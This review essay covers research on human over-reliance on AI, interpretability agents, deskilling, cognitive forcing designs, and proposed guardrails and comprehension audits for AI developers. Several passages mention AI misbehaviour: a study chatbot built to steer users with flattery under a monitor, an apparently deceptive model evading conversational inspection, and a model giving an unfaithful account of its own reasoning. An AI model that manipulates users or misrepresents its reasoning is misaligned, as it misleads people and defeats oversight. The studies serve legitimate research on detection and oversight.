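*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is a small study that has received far more attention than its evidence justifies. It had 54 people write three essays each while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Eighteen participants returned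 to write a fourth essay under a different condition. Those who switched from ChatGPT to no tools showed more connectivity than before, but less than people who had worked without tools from the start.

Weak connectivity doesn't show that anyone's mind got worse. In *Scientific American*'s "Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?", Kosmyna told Nicola Jones that more connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. The participants who switched were also writing about a topic they had already covered, which may use the brain differently from writing about a new one.

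Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on* that Kosmyna's study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how they allowed for chance findings, and reported one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tool, so relying on a tool does not in itself seem to harm recall. The study has almost no bearing on explanation tools, because someone who can't quote an essay that ChatGPT wrote may still be able to judge whether its argument is sound.

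### The range of questions people ask

A person can be skilled and keen and still look in too few places. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could have this effect on science without scientists noticing. In outline:

1. AI tools work better on some questions than on others, especially where data are plentiful and success is easy to measure.
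2. Scientists who use the tools drift towards those questions.
3. They then mistake the hypotheses that their tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing.

Messeri and Crockett call the mistake an illusion of exploratory breadth. It is related to the illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik's team looked for in people who used SHAP scores.

Suppose a researcher asks an interpretability agent why a model flatters its users. The agent tests 40 hypotheses about the model's neurons and reports the best one. The real cause may be that the people who rated the model's answers during training liked flattery, which no experiment on neurons would reveal. But 40 hypotheses look like a thorough search, so a researcher who has read about all of them may not think of any others.

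To show that this illusion exists, researchers would have to compare how widely scientists believe they have searched with how widely they actually have. Messeri and Crockett offer an argument but do not make this comparison. Bibliometric research, which looks for patterns in large numbers of publications, can test only whether the range of topics narrows.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. The researchers measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Papers that used AI covered a range 4.6% narrower than other papers did.

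The difference is small, and AI may not have caused it. Scientists can use machine learning only where they have enough data, and those areas may already have been narrower. The analysis also goes back decades, and much of the AI in it is older than chatbots and has nothing to do with explaining models.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found from preprints (papers posted before peer review) that language models help researchers discover a more varied literature. Finding unfamiliar papers this way could widen a scientist's view, whereas tools that need large datasets pull scientists towards questions for which such datasets exist.

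Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment is better evidence of cause, because they assigned the working methods at random. Students who only approved the AI's proposals produced stories that were more alike and covered fewer genres. But the instructions forbade those students to contribute ideas, so the results don't show that working this way makes people less imaginative.

Mathematicians have a similar worry about proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person reasonably could. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy over their proof reflected a desire to understand it more than doubt that the theorem was true. Mathematicians resumed the argument in 2026 over AI proofs that settle a question without offering much insight. A correct proof at least shows that the theorem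 is true, whereas a description of a neuron may offer no insight and also be wrong.

### When a model teaches people something

AI may also widen what people can think about. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that people learn about a model by talking with it. The model would keep track of what the person knows, offer explanations unprompted, and set tasks slightly beyond what the person can do alone. Kim and colleagues fear that without such help people will fall further behind the systems they build.

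Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour and suits a cooperative model better than a deceptive one. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that inspect the model directly may be better. Even an honest model can give a plausible but unfaithful account of itself, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described how it added two numbers. A model that teaches fluently and patiently could then make false confidence worse. Kim and colleagues therefore want to judge the conversational method partly by results, such as whether developers find faults faster.

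Researchers can use chess to test whether people have learned something from a model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They searched its internal activity for concepts that did not appear in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new ones.

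This is one of the few experiments on the fifth step that tests an explanation tool directly, and its result goes against the critics. But it had only four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero can show which move is better. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check an explanation of what a neuron in a language model does.

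*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey that asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them. The question invited positive answers, and a person can complete a project with AI without being able to do any of it alone. Still, developers who try something new show no obvious loss of imagination.

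### Who does the thinking

In most of these studies, the people who kept or gained skill did part of the reasoning themselves. They asked for hints, questioned the code they had received or solved new puzzles. The others mostly took the answer without working through it.

Because people usually chose how to use the AI, motivation could explain both their choice and their results. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, avoids this problem by reporting an experiment that assigned the tools to students. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that offered hints instead of answers, and others without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised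 without AI. The version with hints largely removed this harm but did not raise scores above those of students who had practised without AI.

An employer who sees only AI-assisted work may be unable to tell whether someone used AI to support their practice or used it instead of practising. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and checked who went on to compete in supervised contests that ban it. The patterns were consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute.

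An interpretability researcher can easily get the kind of practice that helped the chess players. Before an agent edits part of a model, she can write down how she expects the output to change, then compare her prediction with the result. The loan officer could also guess the model's output for each applicant before looking at it. She would find out at once whether her guess was right, but not whether she had judged the borrower correctly.

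## Tests of measures that keep people checking

Guessing a model's output before looking at it is a way to practise, and designers use the same idea to reduce over-reliance by making people think before the AI's answer can influence them. In short experiments, some of these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often, but over-reliance remained common, and other designs had no clear effect. The evidence that accountability makes people check more is also mixed. A set of guardrails for AI-written explanations and an oral examination for people who build AI systems are more ambitious measures, but both are still only proposals.

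### Judging before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in a program that make users stop and think. One asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for the suggestion, and one showed it only on request.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

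| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points. Forcing people to stop and think reduced that loss by 19 points but hardly changed their accuracy across all the questions. Because the AI was usually right, this implies that they also rejected slightly more good advice. They relied on the AI less, but did not clearly become better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

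Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but were not significantly less willing to use them. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose among designs by user satisfaction could easily choose a worse one.

The extra time could matter more at work. A loan officer who has to judge every application before she sees the model's output must read every file as if she had no model. The bank would get a second opinion but save little of her time.

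In another experiment, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with an AI system that gave wrong assessments. Only the order varied, and people who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first. But recording a judgement first is weak protection if people can change it afterwards. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone decided alone first, and those who saw explanations still switched to the AI's answer in more than half of disagreements.

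### Partial explanations

Designers can also withhold part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network of points and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

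People who saw partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none, and people who saw full explanations followed fewer still. This result fits poorly with the theory that people think harder when they are told less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) may explain the result better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's help, and over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money on offer for a right answer. A full explanation of a path or a grammar correction makes a mistake easier to find, because the reader can add up the distances or apply the rule. Hiding half of the explanation makes the mistake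 harder to find. At the bank, neither a full nor a partial explanation would help much, because the loan officer has nothing to check a SHAP score against.

Designers also cannot safely tailor explanations to the user. People who scored high on need for cognition, a scale of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, gained more from explanations in de Jong's experiments, and in some respects more from forcing in Buçinca's. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found the reverse when they re-analysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, explanations of individual cases reduced over-reliance among people who scored lower on the scale and increased it among those who scored higher. That result rests on only 133 decisions and may not replicate, but it gives a bank no reason to assume that analysts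 who enjoy effortful thinking are safe from over-reliance.

### Questions and warnings

Users of newer AI systems often have to judge a long draft and a plan for producing it, which takes much more reading than judging a single prediction. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put a fault into three of the five plans, such as leaving out an essential step.

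One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The people who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the people who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

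Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but their evidence supports only the claim that it worked better than the other exercise. A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than in the control group. However, that analysis also contradicts the raw figures on which tasks were harder, so a coding mistake may have reversed the signs of its estimates.

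In separate interviews, 12 people talked through the tasks, and the questions in the exercises often prompted them to look at source material they had skipped. One complained that the question about changes "interrupted my thought process". In the main experiment, the groups reported about the same mental workload.

A warning alone may work as well as a warning with a compulsory written response. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery, while separate software monitored the chat. People who had no help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% for people who received a warning at the right moment. Requiring a written response as well had no detectable benefit, though with 30 people in each group, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

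The people who received warnings did not report noticing more manipulation. They may have followed the monitor much as others followed the chatbot. The researchers describe the monitor as a second layer of persuasion and recommend that someone independent audit it too. During the study, its output matched the scripted manipulation only about 80% of the time.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations alone are often not enough to reduce automation bias, while more effort at verification does reduce it. The difficulty is getting people to keep making that effort after an experiment ends. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) notes that researchers have mainly tested designs meant to keep people checking in single sessions. An officer who has to type in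 her own judgement every time may be giving it very little thought by the 5,000th case.

### Feeling accountable

Institutions can change what people expect to answer for without changing what the screen shows. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her team as experimental evidence that people who see themselves as accountable check more and show less automation bias.

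The team's results with airline pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling some pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

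That comparison doesn't show that accountability caused the checking, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Pilots are also accountable for their flying every day, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. However, in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Making people accountable may therefore work best when they don't already expect to answer for their decisions.

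The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared. To find out whether staff checked something, an employer should therefore look at records made at the time, because even an honest person may misremember.

### Guardrails for AI-written explanations

None of these experiments deals with a million AI-written descriptions of a model's parts, which nobody could judge one by one in any order. In their survey of research on the internals of models, Barez and colleagues propose five layers of protection for this case:

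1. Experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. They don't know which ones came from the random sample, which an automated check flagged and which have already passed other tests.
2. Software generates each explanation several times, with different settings or different models, and sends inconsistent ones for review. For some of them, it also changes the model's internal activity to test whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect.
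3. Auditors build parts whose activity should mislead the explainer, and see whether it does.
4. The explainer reports how confident it is and its estimated error rate, and auditors test it on parts whose function they already know.
5. Regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed a human or causal check, and order a new check when developers change the model or the tool.

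A random sample works well for finding common faults. If k explanations contain a dangerous error, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Dangerous errors | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 200 | More than 99.9% |

If thousands of explanations contained three dangerous errors, the experts would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one. If they recognized only half of the errors they saw, their chance of catching one would fall to about 7%. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read 54% of all the explanations.

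The automated layers could do much more about rare errors. Suppose the consistency and causal checks flag half of all dangerous errors, and experts examine everything flagged and recognize every error they see. If the checks catch or miss each error independently, the chance of finding at least one of the three rises from 14% to 89%. It rises only to 57% if the checks catch either all three or none because the errors share a cause, such as a blind spot common to all the explainer models.

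Tests with planted or known answers have a different weakness, because an explainer could pass the third and fourth layers and still do badly on the faults that matter. The kinds of tool that found planted faults in AuditBench did not help Karvonen's agents with behaviour that nobody had planted.

The fifth layer, a label showing readers which explanations nobody has checked, takes little effort and would directly address false confidence. It works only if the label stays attached when somebody copies the explanation into a summary for managers.

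### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent experts question an AI company's staff to find out whether they understand work that they directed and approved, including work that AI agents did for them.

The unit is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, a change to how a model is trained, or a new dataset. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

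Auditors follow the company's projects and choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, are new, or show signs that nobody has read them closely. They study the code, results and records of decisions before they tell the team. The meeting then takes place at short notice, so that people have little time to learn what they should already know.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. People must also disclose anything they learned only after approving the work. The required depth depends on the subject.

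| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | Model internals, root causes of the model's behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills minor gaps, or fail. A team that fails must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back every release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions usually stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work also stops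 until it does.

In one of Bodkin's invented examples, a team answers questions about overall design well but fails on a follow-up question. In another, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands exactly what it put off.

The lowest tier limits what these audits could do about explanation tools, because builders need to know no more about a model's internals than the field does, and for large models the field knows little. This is reasonable, since a stricter rule would fail everybody. But if a team asks an interpretability agent why its model flatters users and gets a plausible, false answer, the team could still pass by explaining which experiments the agent ran and how it reached its conclusion. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. Critics most fear that teams will read only the agent's summary, and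 the audit could still catch a team that had done so.

### Cost, gaming and independence

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a first trial of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's time. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits, or about 4,100 auditor hours at the same number of hours per audit. Like a 5% sample of explanations, the audits are therefore suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them to do, but they could easily miss the one team that has lost track of something dangerous.

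Teams might also cheat by cramming or by reading out AI-written answers. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice, unseen questions and the ban on AI answers make this hard, and that auditors can fail a team they suspect. They also want to remove the motive by forbidding managers from punishing anyone for a poor result.

That promise also answers the objection that the audits would turn engineers into moral crumple zones. But Bodkin and colleagues hope that staff will study their work more carefully because they feel accountable, and an examination without personal consequences may not produce that feeling. Having to explain themselves to an expert may be enough, and a delayed release would still be embarrassing. Only a trial could show which effect is stronger.

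The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent, because those who depend on a company for fees or access have a reason to pass its teams. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law that requires outside audits, prevents companies from choosing their auditors, and has a separate body supervise the auditors. They concede that few organizations have the necessary expertise and that most of those rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The supervising body would also have to watch for auditors who rely too heavily on AI themselves, since the proposal lets them use it to prepare.

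Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with no failures would be hard to interpret. The staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. The researchers plan to have two auditors grade each team separately, which would show whether the grades are consistent but not whether they are right. A company could learn more by planting faults in some of its own projects, telling a randomly chosen half of the teams that they may face an audit, and counting how many faults each half finds.
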